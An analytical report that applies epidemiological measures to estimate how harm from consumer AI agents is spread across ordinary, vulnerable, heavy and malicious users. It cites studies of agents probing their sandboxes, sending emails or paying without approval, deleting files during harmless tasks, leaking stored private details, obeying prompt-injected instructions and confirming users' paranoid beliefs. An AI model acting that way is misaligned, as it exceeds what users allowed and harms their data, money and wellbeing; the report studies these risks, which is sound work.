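Attributable fractions cannot divide total harm into separate shares for each cause, such as 30% for reckless users, 20% for attackers and 50% for faults in the product, because many events have several causes and removing any one of them would have prevented the event.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an agent that reads it forwards the user's bank statement to a stranger. The agent should not have obeyed the email, but the user would also have stopped it if they hadn't switched off approval requests. If 100 leaks happen this way, fixing the agent would have prevented all 100, and so would leaving approval requests on. Each cause therefore has an attributable fraction of 100%. A company could truthfully attribute all of the leaks to reckless users, and its critics all of them to the product.

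Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, traces how this problem affected a famous table of the causes of cancer that Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. Their best estimates for the separate causes added up to 97%. They knew that cancers could have more than one cause and warned readers not to add the figures, but many people treated the table as a complete account. Peto's revised version, published in 1985, listed the total as "200 or more" percent.

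Another discrepancy comes from the arithmetic alone. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which one exposure affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, another affects 30% and triples it, and nobody has both. Levin's formula gives 16.7% of cases for the first and 37.5% for the second, a total of 54%, yet removing both exposures would prevent only 44% of cases. The separate calculations are too high because each one leaves the other group's excess cases out of the total. Dividing each group's excess by the same total gives 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%. Anyone who estimates separate fractions for reckless, vulnerable and malicious users should check for this error.

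A broad definition of the exposure can also inflate the fraction. Levine points out that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%, which would not be useful. A company could get a similar result by defining high-risk users as everyone who lets an agent send email. Nearly all misdirected emails would then be attributable to high-risk use, even though most of the group would be ordinary users.

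### Excess events and blame

Even a correct attributable fraction may understate how often a cause was involved. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a hypothetical group of former military personnel who were exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess is six cases, or 25% of the total. The radiation may have caused those six cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or it may have brought on all 24 cases five years early, six of which would otherwise have occurred after the study ended. In the second scenario the radiation contributed to every case, but the case counts are the same in both.

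The same ambiguity applies to the 400 events among reckless users. Of these, 380 are excess, but recklessness may have contributed to more, for instance by bringing forward a deletion that would have happened later in the year anyway. The calculation also does not show which 20 events would have happened regardless. It can help a company estimate the effect of a change in behaviour, but it cannot settle who should pay for a particular loss.

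### An attributable fraction for agents' own behaviour

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, applied these methods to agents. They followed 200 agents much as epidemiologists follow a group of people for years to see who falls ill. The agents ran on nine models, which the paper compares to people's genes. Each agent did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, for a total of 3,600 task runs.

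The exposure was "curiosity", which meant opening a file in the task folder that the agent did not need. Jiang and Colditz told each agent which files it needed and that the others were not part of the task, but did not tell it to open or avoid them. The outcome was "probing", which meant going beyond the assignment, for example by looking outside the task folder, inspecting the machine's settings, trying something the sandbox blocked, or using private information the agent had found. Jiang and Colditz scored both behaviours from automatic logs using fixed rules, and a human reviewer agreed with the scores on all 50 tasks in a random sample.

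Agents were curious in 23% of tasks and probed in 18%. Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed, and they did so in about nine of their 18 tasks on average. This concentration may partly reflect differences between the nine models.

Jiang and Colditz then compared agents that had been curious earlier in the same task with agents that had never been curious. After adjusting for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, they found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high following curiosity (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). They estimated that, if curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid 25% of probing events (interval 5% to 38%).

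Curiosity probably raised the chance of probing in a task by less than the figure of 1.96 suggests, because that figure is an odds ratio and probing was common. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Odds ratios and risk ratios are nearly equal for rare events but differ more for common ones. In an example from Benichou, 40% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people fall ill, which gives a risk ratio of 2 but an odds ratio of 2.67.

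The 25% also depends on the assumption that curiosity causes probing. An agent that is stuck on an error might search its own folder for help and then search the rest of the machine. The error would then have caused both the curiosity and the probing. Jiang and Colditz suggest that limiting which files an agent can open might prevent some probing, but a stuck agent might look elsewhere. A file limit could also add to the count, since trying something that the sandbox blocks is a form of probing.

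Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later 12, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Jiang and Colditz concluded that, if curiosity leads to probing, the danger would not go away by itself as agents gained experience. The result could also be a reason to doubt that curiosity causes probing, because if it accounted for a quarter of probing events, its decline should have reduced probing by two or three percentage points. The evidence is weak either way because every agent did the tasks in the same order, and the later tasks may have offered more opportunities to probe.

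In a second group of 106 agents, Jiang and Colditz studied whether agents that checked their data before analysing it made fewer mistakes. They estimated the effect of a partial change, in which every agent checked as often as the top quarter already did. If the link between checking and mistakes is causal, this change would have reduced wrong or missing answers by about 7% (interval 0% to 14%). This estimate is closer to what a company could hope to achieve than one that assumes perfect behaviour.

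Neither result can show whether ordinary or high-risk users account for most of the harm. Both studies examined agents in a sandbox, with no users, and an agent can probe without harming anyone. To apply the method to users, a company would have to follow a known number of them, record their settings and tasks before anything went wrong, and count the harmful events that followed. Incident reports cannot replace that kind of study because, as Jiang and Colditz point out, the reports can identify harmful events but cannot give a rate without the number of agents at risk.

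## How ordinary use of agents causes harm

The examples so far have assumed that ordinary users face at least a small risk of a harmful event. This is plausible because agents can damage things while completing a harmless task, obey instructions hidden in an email, or come with unsafe default settings. Even a very small risk per task adds up over years of use. Researchers have good evidence that agents can cause harm in these ways, but much weaker evidence about how often they do.

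### Damage during harmless tasks

Someone asks a coding agent for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. The script must not add the same lines again if it runs more than once. The agent meets this requirement by having the script empty the source file after copying it. Since the script works, the user may not notice that the source file is now blank.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this example in *VERIHARM-BENCH* to illustrate what they call "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless request but causes unintended damage. They started with 200 tasks that require shell scripts, which are lists of text commands for a computer. An AI model slightly reworded each task, either leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom, and wrote an automatic test for one kind of damage. An agent then tried the reworded task. If the agent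 failed the task or avoided the damage, the model could try again, up to five times in all. This produced 1,046 cases in which an agent completed the task and did the damage, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that AI judges scored highest for quality.

They then tested four stronger agents that had played no part in building the benchmark. On average, they completed 37.0% of the tasks without causing the damage and 58.2% while causing it, for a total completion rate of 95.1%. The safest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7% of tasks safely. Some of the damage may not count as real harm, because human reviewers judged only 84% of a sample of 25 tasks to be valid. However, each test checked for only one kind of damage and would have missed any other.

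In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had earlier used a similar method, AutoElicit, on agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. They began with 361 rewordings of 66 ordinary tasks and refined each one up to ten times. In one case, a user wanted a restricted account for remote access, and the agent turned on password logins for the entire system.

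Jones and colleagues first ran every original task five times on their two main agents and dropped any task that led to harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 then did something harmful on up to 72.5% of the rewordings of tasks in basic system programs, and up to 60.8% of those that involved several applications. The figures for OpenAI's Operator were 81.6% and 67.8%. Most of the rewordings that led to harm needed at least one round of refinement.

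The researchers searched for wordings that caused harm, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in daily use. Chen and colleagues kept a task only if it had already led an agent to do damage. Jones and colleagues changed the wording repeatedly until the agent did something harmful or they ran out of attempts.

To turn the 58.2% into a per-task risk, a company would also have to know what share of everyday requests resemble those in the benchmark. The benchmark cannot be used to estimate that share because it contains only dangerous wordings. If one everyday request in 1,000 resembles them, harmful success would add about 1 in 1,700 to the per-task risk. If only one in 100,000 does, it would add about 1 in 170,000.

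The original tasks in the AutoElicit study, before rewording, are closer to normal use. The published task counts imply that 8 of the 66 tasks led Haiku to do something harmful in at least one of five runs, and that 10 led Operator to do so. That would be at least 2–3% of all runs. The rate in daily use is probably much lower, since Jones and colleagues chose tasks in which some harm was plausible. Their automatic evaluator also raised false alarms. Human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the harmful verdicts they checked on reworded tasks. Even so, agents seem to cause harm sometimes when nobody has reworded the task to provoke it.

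Jones and colleagues also left out simple slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because they were studying agents that misjudge what the user wants. A count of total harm should include slips too, because they can also cause users to lose files.

### From coding tasks to consumer errands

Results for coding agents may not apply to consumer agents. Chen and colleagues' tasks involve scripts, file permissions and server settings, which most Muse users probably never touch, although OpenClaw can run the same kinds of command. Their agents also had no user to ask, and an agent that stopped without submitting its work received an automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement. A consumer agent can check with its user, which should prevent some damage. But some mistakes in consumer errands, such as sending the wrong email, are harder to undo than deleting a file that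 has a backup.

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested errands of this kind in a simulated world of shops, landlords and friends, with a simulated user who answered questions. They compared Fo, a personal assistant made by their employer, Wajo, with OpenClaw and with three models that had only basic instructions.

Some tasks were traps, in which the user had not agreed to the obvious next step. For example, a user might ask the assistant to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without approving it for sending. Each trap had a matching task in which the same step was correct, so an assistant could not do well simply by refusing to act.

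OpenClaw, with its default settings, overstepped in 46 of 174 trap runs, or 26%. The models with basic instructions did so in 25% to 41% of runs, and Fo in 6%. When shipping costs pushed an order over budget, a model with basic instructions would pay and tell the user afterwards. Fo also tried to email people without permission, including a landlord the user was only complaining about, but a separate check held the message until the user answered.

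Like the coding benchmarks, these tests used situations where mistakes are likely, so OpenClaw's 26% doesn't measure how often it fails on ordinary errands. Many of the violations were also minor or doubtful. When Olieslagers and colleagues read the 163 violations by the three models with basic instructions, they found 76 clear harms. The others were debatable or came from errors in the grading or the test setup. OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo. Wajo also has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work.

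Some everyday hazards are harder for an agent to recognize than an unapproved email. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on hazards such as allergies and drug interactions, which an agent can recognize only by combining two facts that seem harmless separately. For example, an agent might order a dish shown on one screen and overlook an allergy listed on another. *SEAM* does not compare its rates of harmful action with those from other benchmarks, because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm.

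### Hostile instructions in ordinary content

In one of Wajo's tests, a building manager on an email thread asked the assistant to contact a moving company, and the assistant tried to do so although its user had not asked it to. The building manager meant no harm, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding an instruction in an email, document or web page, a technique known as prompt injection.

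An ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the morning's mail or the price of a hotel room, could expose a browser agent to an attack that harms the user. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document or advertisement the agent loads could carry a malicious instruction.

Developers measure how often such attacks succeed, and the results depend heavily on the setting. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

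Newer models are much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

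Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is nearly immune to prompt injection applies to its own software. An open-source agent might use the same model with weaker protection around it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly reports that GPT-5.6 had become better at resisting malicious instructions given to it directly, but that security against instructions in outside content still depended on the permissions and controls around the model. Even for Anthropic's software, a true attack success rate of about 2% could still produce the reported result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

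Total harm also depends on how often agents encounter attacks, which these tests do not measure. Suppose each user's agent reads one malicious instruction a year and obeys 1% of them. Each user would then average 0.01 harmful events a year from attacks alone, as many as the ordinary users in the first example had from all causes. Ten million users would have 100,000 such events a year, or 1,000 if only one agent in 100 encountered an attack each year. If attackers sent out enough additional attacks, total harm could therefore rise even as a smaller share of attacks succeeded.

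### Default settings

People run OpenClaw on home computers or rented servers. An insecure setup can leave the program's control panel open to the internet, and a stranger who finds it may be able to use whatever the agent can access. Security firms began counting these exposed installations in early 2026, as OpenClaw was becoming popular.

| Security firm | Date in 2026 | Exposed installations |
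|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | 135,000 |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 |

The earliest count comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which searched for web pages with the control panel's title. Bitsight's figure comes from Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, where Cruz describes exposing an installation as "remarkably easy". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's figure of 40,214. The two highest figures come from a post on longform.social, which attributes the gap between them to differences in timing and method, so the table does not show that exposure peaked in February and then fell.

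These figures do not measure how many people were harmed. SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the 40,214 installations it observed vulnerable, but it linked only 549 (1.4%) to earlier breach activity. An exposed installation may be an empty test, or it may hold someone's entire mailbox. The share of OpenClaw users who are exposed is also unknown, because nobody knows how many copies are running.

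It is unclear whether these exposed users changed a safe default setting or kept an unsafe one, because Censys and SecurityScorecard describe the default differently. Censys wrote that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same computer by default, and that its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote access. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard said the program listens on every network connection by default, including the public internet. The two firms may have examined different versions or installation methods.

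Even users who changed the default may not have chosen their setup deliberately. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that exposed installations were concentrated at major cloud and hosting providers, which suggested that people were reusing the same insecure setups. Someone who copies a setup from a popular guide may not know it is unsafe.

Users have reported many other problems with access. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* 2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and 358 security-labelled issues on its GitHub page. They kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete security concerns, and identified 521 instances of weaknesses in them. Access was the largest category, at 35.3%, and covered permissive defaults, exposed control panels, weak authentication and agents that exceeded their permissions. One user who had connected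 OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram reported that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that attackers could exploit the reported problems. People are also more likely to post when something goes wrong, so the study cannot show how often harm occurs. It does help show how much users must do to make the default setup safer. The most common advice in the comments was to limit what the agent can access, followed by running it in an isolated environment. One commenter said nobody should run OpenClaw directly on a computer and recommended a container (a sealed-off software environment) with read-only permissions. Many people who can install OpenClaw would not know how to set that up.

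Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, argue that OpenClaw's most serious weaknesses came from the same design choices that made it easy to use. People without technical expertise could control it through a messaging app, give it broad access to their computers, and add skills from a marketplace that anyone could contribute to. An early audit of that marketplace found that 341 of 2,857 skills (about 12%) were malicious. A user could install a malicious skill while using OpenClaw much as its makers intended.

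Users often complain about the conditions under which an agent works. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) used an AI model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw by what the user cared about and whether they got it. Users got what they cared about in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People seldom write about a risk that came to nothing, so the second figure doesn't measure safety. But users' concerns were especially likely to involve things like cost, what the agent could access, and when it had to ask the user.

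Some people with unsafe installations may only have kept a default or copied a guide, so it would be a mistake to call them all reckless. If nearly everyone keeps the same default, they are ordinary users, even if their risk is high. Comparing them with one another would not reveal the danger, just as comparing people in Rose's example of a population where everyone smokes would not reveal the danger of smoking.

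It is more reasonable to call someone reckless if they remove a safeguard after reading a clear warning, but even this depends on what alternatives they had. OpenClaw 2026.3.2 turned tools off by default, according to the third-party blog Remote OpenClaw. Since the agent can do little without tools, nearly every user will have to turn some back on. Turning on the calendar tool to use a calendar is ordinary use, but turning on every tool at once to avoid further questions is closer to recklessness.

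A safer default also doesn't protect people who never install it. Techzine reported that a version of OpenClaw released on January 29 fixed the vulnerabilities SecurityScorecard described, but most of the installations in the scan were running older versions.

### Risk that builds up with use

Let p be the per-task risk, and suppose that tasks are independent, so that a mishap in one does not affect the chance of a mishap in another. The chance of completing n tasks without a harmful event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one event is:

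1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each task independently carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A person who gives an agent 500 tasks a year would reach 1,000 tasks in two years. After 10,000 tasks, the chance would be 63%.

Users average 0.1 events each over 1,000 tasks. This is slightly higher than the 9.5% chance of having at least one event, because some people have more than one. Ten million such users would have a million events, affecting about 952,000 people.

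That last number depends on everyone having the same risk. If 1% of users had a per-task risk of 1 in 100 and the rest had none, there would still be about a million events, but they would affect only about 100,000 people, with ten events each on average.

The risk may also change as an agent accumulates memories. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical practice's assistant that has stored notes about one patient's diabetes. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication, the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. No attacker is involved, and the assistant could not have made this mistake before it stored the notes.

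This effect is difficult to measure by counting mistakes over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues first ran an email agent on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, they gave agents the same 40 test requests at different stages of memory growth and compared each answer with that of an agent without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent without memory had answered safely and the unsafe content came from stored memory.

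In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, agents that searched widely through old memories reached memory-induced violation rates of roughly 30–50%, while agents that relied on recent memories often stayed at 10–20%. The increase generally remained when the researchers shuffled the order of earlier tasks, so it seems to come mainly from the amount of stored material.

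Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw, on 20 tasks that a software developer might delegate. They added up to 20,000 tokens (small chunks of text) of harmless, unrelated notes to the agent's memory and checked whether it exposed dummy passwords. Exposure became more common as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and program tested, and no agent pointed out the problem. With GPT-5.4, exposure reached two of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and six on SecLaw.

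These rates are also too high to apply to daily use. The researchers tested the office assistants on requests that had caused violations in a pilot test, though randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Not every kind of misbehaviour increases with experience. The agents that Jiang and Colditz followed probed about as often in later tasks as in earlier ones, although 18 tasks may be too few to show a gradual change.

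If memory raised the per-task risk steadily from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one harmful event would be about 18%, compared with 9.5% if the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000. A company that tested only new installations would miss the increase.

Some harm may build up without any task going wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety assessments neglect harms that develop through repeated use. For example, details that people share for separate tasks can reveal more when combined, and repeated answers can come to seem more credible.

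An agent might book a clinic appointment, ask for more time to pay a bill and find a divorce lawyer, all as its user wanted. Together, the records of those tasks would form a profile that the user never meant to create. The formula above leaves out any harm from that profile because it includes only tasks that end in a harmful event.

In their position paper, Li and colleagues apply research mainly on social media to conversational AI, so they suggest how agents might cause harm but do not measure it. They acknowledge that repeated use can help people, and that a change in someone's beliefs or habits is not by itself evidence of harm. To study these effects, researchers would have to define the harm first and then follow the same users over time.

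## How unevenly harm is spread across users

Ordinary use can cause harm, but most of the harm may come from higher-risk users. Some are in crisis, some run agents all day with approval requests switched off, and a few set out to defraud people. Their share of the total harm depends on how many of them there are and how high their risk is. The best data on this come from chatbots and coding agents, so they are only a rough guide to agents that handle a person's mail and money.

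### Vulnerable people and a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examline about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one severe pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

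A small AI model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding help, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability. Acute distress or a major disruption to someone's life counted as moderate vulnerability, and a crisis that badly impaired their judgement as severe.

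Severe potential for false beliefs, or "reality distortion", appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The rate also rose with the user's vulnerability, so some people seem to be at much higher risk than others.

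Vulnerable people may not account for most cases of disempowerment potential. Calculating their share requires the number of conversations that had both vulnerability and disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues chart the rate at each level of vulnerability but do not print the numbers. They report that 31,222 conversations, about 2% of the sample, had moderate or severe vulnerability. At least moderate disempowerment potential appeared in 7,200 conversations for false beliefs, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions.

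Those totals imply that between 13,172 and 28,255 conversations had at least one of the three kinds of potential, depending on how much the kinds overlapped. For vulnerable people to account for most of these cases, roughly 21% of their conversations would need to have had at least moderate potential at the low end of that range, and 45% at the high end. Both figures are well above the 8% rate for relationships, the riskiest subject, but they are not impossible for people in acute distress. The totals therefore don't show whether vulnerability was absent or mild in most cases.

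The data are a little better for comparing subjects, because Anthropic's summary gives each subject's rate and its share of conversations. About 26% of conversations touched on business and finance, where the rate was about 1.2%, or roughly 4,700 conversations. Fewer than 8% were about relationships and lifestyle. If the true share was 4%, a rate of 8% would give about 4,800 conversations, about the same as for business, even though each conversation about relationships was nearly seven times as likely to be a problem. Software development was the most common subject, at about 40% of conversations, but it produced few cases because its rate was close to zero.

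The rarest findings are the least certain. One reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suggested that the rate of false positives might be higher than the reported rate of severe cases. This objection is serious because if Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe for reality distortion, those errors would account for about 1,100 of the 1,140 cases. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, but a sample of 50 is too small to detect an error rate of 1%.

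The link with vulnerability could also be partly an error, because the same model rated both from the same text. Signs of a crisis might have led the model to rate the rest of the conversation more harshly.

Most of these cases also involve only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since they include only people who revealed what had happened in the same conversation, and many people would not have known that anything was wrong. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average.

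The study counts conversations, so it cannot show how many people were involved. One person in a long crisis might have had dozens of the 31,222 vulnerable conversations. It also covers a chatbot, which can draft an angry message to a user's former partner but cannot send it. An agent with access to the user's messages could send it, which might make vulnerability matter more. For other harms, vulnerability may matter very little. An agent can misread an instruction and delete the wrong folder whatever its user's state of mind.

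### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

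These figures count people in distress, most of whom might have been in distress even if they had never used ChatGPT, and some of whom may have felt better for using it. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society, and that a system for detecting rare conditions will flag some people who do not have them. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how often ChatGPT made someone's condition worse. OpenAI reported that an update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, but it did not give the rate of such responses in ordinary use, either before or after the update. The figures are also more than a year old, and OpenAI expected them to change as its methods and users changed.

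The number of published incidents is far lower. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of an OECD database for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. An AI model found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Most concerned actual self-harm, lawsuits over it, or chatbots' general tendency to respond badly. The true number of people harmed is presumably far higher than 77 and far lower than the number in distress, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

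Even so, OpenAI's percentages show how much higher a very small group's risk must be for that group to account for most of the harm. If 0.15% of users are at high risk, the break-even risk ratio is about 666. A ratio that high is plausible for self-harm, because people with no suicidal thoughts are at very little risk of it, but it is hard to believe for mistaken purchases. A person in crisis might make more of these mistakes or notice fewer of them, but the difference is probably not a factor of hundreds. More users must also be in crisis at some point in a year than in any one week, which would lower the break-even ratio.

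### Heavy use

A person who gives an agent many tasks can have a high yearly risk even if each task is unusually safe. The ordinary user in the first example averaged 0.01 harmful events a year. Suppose a heavy user gives an agent 50 tasks a day but is careful enough to halve the usual risk per task, to 1 in 100,000. Over the year's 18,250 tasks, this person would average about 0.18 events, 18 times as many as the ordinary user. Such users would account for about 16% of events if they made up 1% of all users, and almost half if they made up 5%.

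Some people already use coding agents this much. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Much of that time is professional work, so the figure doesn't show that people use Muse or Dots for nearly as long.

The length of tasks varies even more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or its user stepped in. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A long stretch may include hundreds of actions, each of which could go wrong. If a company counted that stretch as one task, the task would look very dangerous even if none of its actions were unusually risky.

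### Loose supervision

Experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. New Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it for hundreds of sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks the change reflects growing trust. Many experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, so switching off approval requests is not always reckless.

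Skipping permission checks is too common to identify a small group of high-risk users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking before it ran shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed altogether.

Bypassing the checks may also add less risk than expected, because people who see approval requests usually approve them. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests, though most of those were probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. During the task, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about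 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

If manual approval stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands, people who bypass it let through about 1.16 times as many as people who keep it, assuming both groups give their agents similar work. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own files, in which case the real ratio would be higher. But the ratio would have to exceed 3 for the quarter of sessions with no checks to account for most of the damage.

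The comparison changes if the other users have a better safeguard. In auto mode, a separate AI system checks each action and blocks those that seem dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous commands, assuming 250 of them come up in sessions with no checks and neither people nor agents change their behaviour.

| | Other sessions use manual approval | Other sessions use auto mode |
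|---|---|---|
| Commands that run in sessions with no checks | 250 | 250 |
| Commands that run in all other sessions | 648 | 83 |
| Total that run | 898 | 333 |
| Share from sessions with no checks | 28% | 75% |

Auto mode would cut total harm by almost two-thirds. The people who had switched off the checks would then cause most of the harm instead of a minority of it, even though their behavior hadn't changed. As agents become safer for people who keep the default settings, a larger share of the remaining harm will probably come from people who change them.

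Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but flagged sessions are not typical, and people who chose auto mode may have differed from other users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. It made that change for most individual subscribers in August 2026, so the figures on how people supervised Claude Code before then may be out of date.

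### Malicious users

Harm could be most concentrated among malicious users, because one person can direct an agent at thousands of victims and keep finding new ones, whereas accidents such as losing one's own files have a natural limit. In the first example, the 9.9 million ordinary users had 99,000 harmful events a year in total. If 100 of the 10 million users were fraudsters, and each used an agent to defraud 1,000 people, they would add 100,000 events. These fraudsters would make up 0.001% of users and account for slightly more harmful events than all the ordinary users combined.

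It is very hard to tell how accurate this is. Sharma and colleagues removed malicious conversations before their analysis, so their results don't cover fraud. Companies can report on the misusers they catch, but they may not catch the most careful ones. Incident databases don't solve the problem either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record regardless of how many victims it had, so its counts cannot show how many people each incident affected.

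Some of the people who cause harm through an agent may not use it at all. If someone hides instructions in an email and 1,000 agents follow them, the harm comes through the agents of 1,000 users, nearly all of them ordinary. A malicious skill in OpenClaw's marketplace can spread harm in the same way. In such cases, very few people cause harm that is spread across many users. To reduce it, a company would have to block the attackers or make every agent better at resisting them, because restricting its riskiest customers would not work.

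### A comparison with fake news on Twitter

Fake news sharing on social media is a well-measured example of extreme concentration. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter during the 2020 presidential election. They found that 2,107 of these voters, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. The researchers chose the 80% cutoff and measured how few people it took to reach it.

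On average, these "supersharers" posted about 1,250 times as many fake news links as other people in the study. A group of the same size would have accounted for half of all the fake news links by posting only about 314 times as many as other people. Drinking is far less concentrated than fake news sharing.

This is partly because a few people do most of the posting on Twitter. About 1.7% of the voters posted 80% of the links to other political news, but fake news was considerably more concentrated. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1% of the supersharers were bots. The rest seem to have been real people who repeatedly retweeted by hand. The supersharers' average age was 58, and 59% were women.

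A shared link can do harm only if someone reads it, and supersharers had an audience. About 5% of the voters followed at least one of them, and supersharers supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues concluded that measures aimed at supersharers, or limits on retweeting, could greatly reduce people's exposure to fake news while affecting very few users.

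Malicious use of agents could easily follow this pattern, because fraudsters and supersharers both act deliberately and can repeat what they do with almost no effort. Accidents are less likely to, because people rarely want their agent to delete the wrong files, and most would probably become more careful after it happened once. An accident-prone user might have ten or 20 times the usual number of accidents, but it seems unlikely that anyone would reach 1,250 times without very heavy use. The Twitter study is therefore a better guide to deliberate harm than to accidents during ordinary errands.

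### The missing study of personal agents

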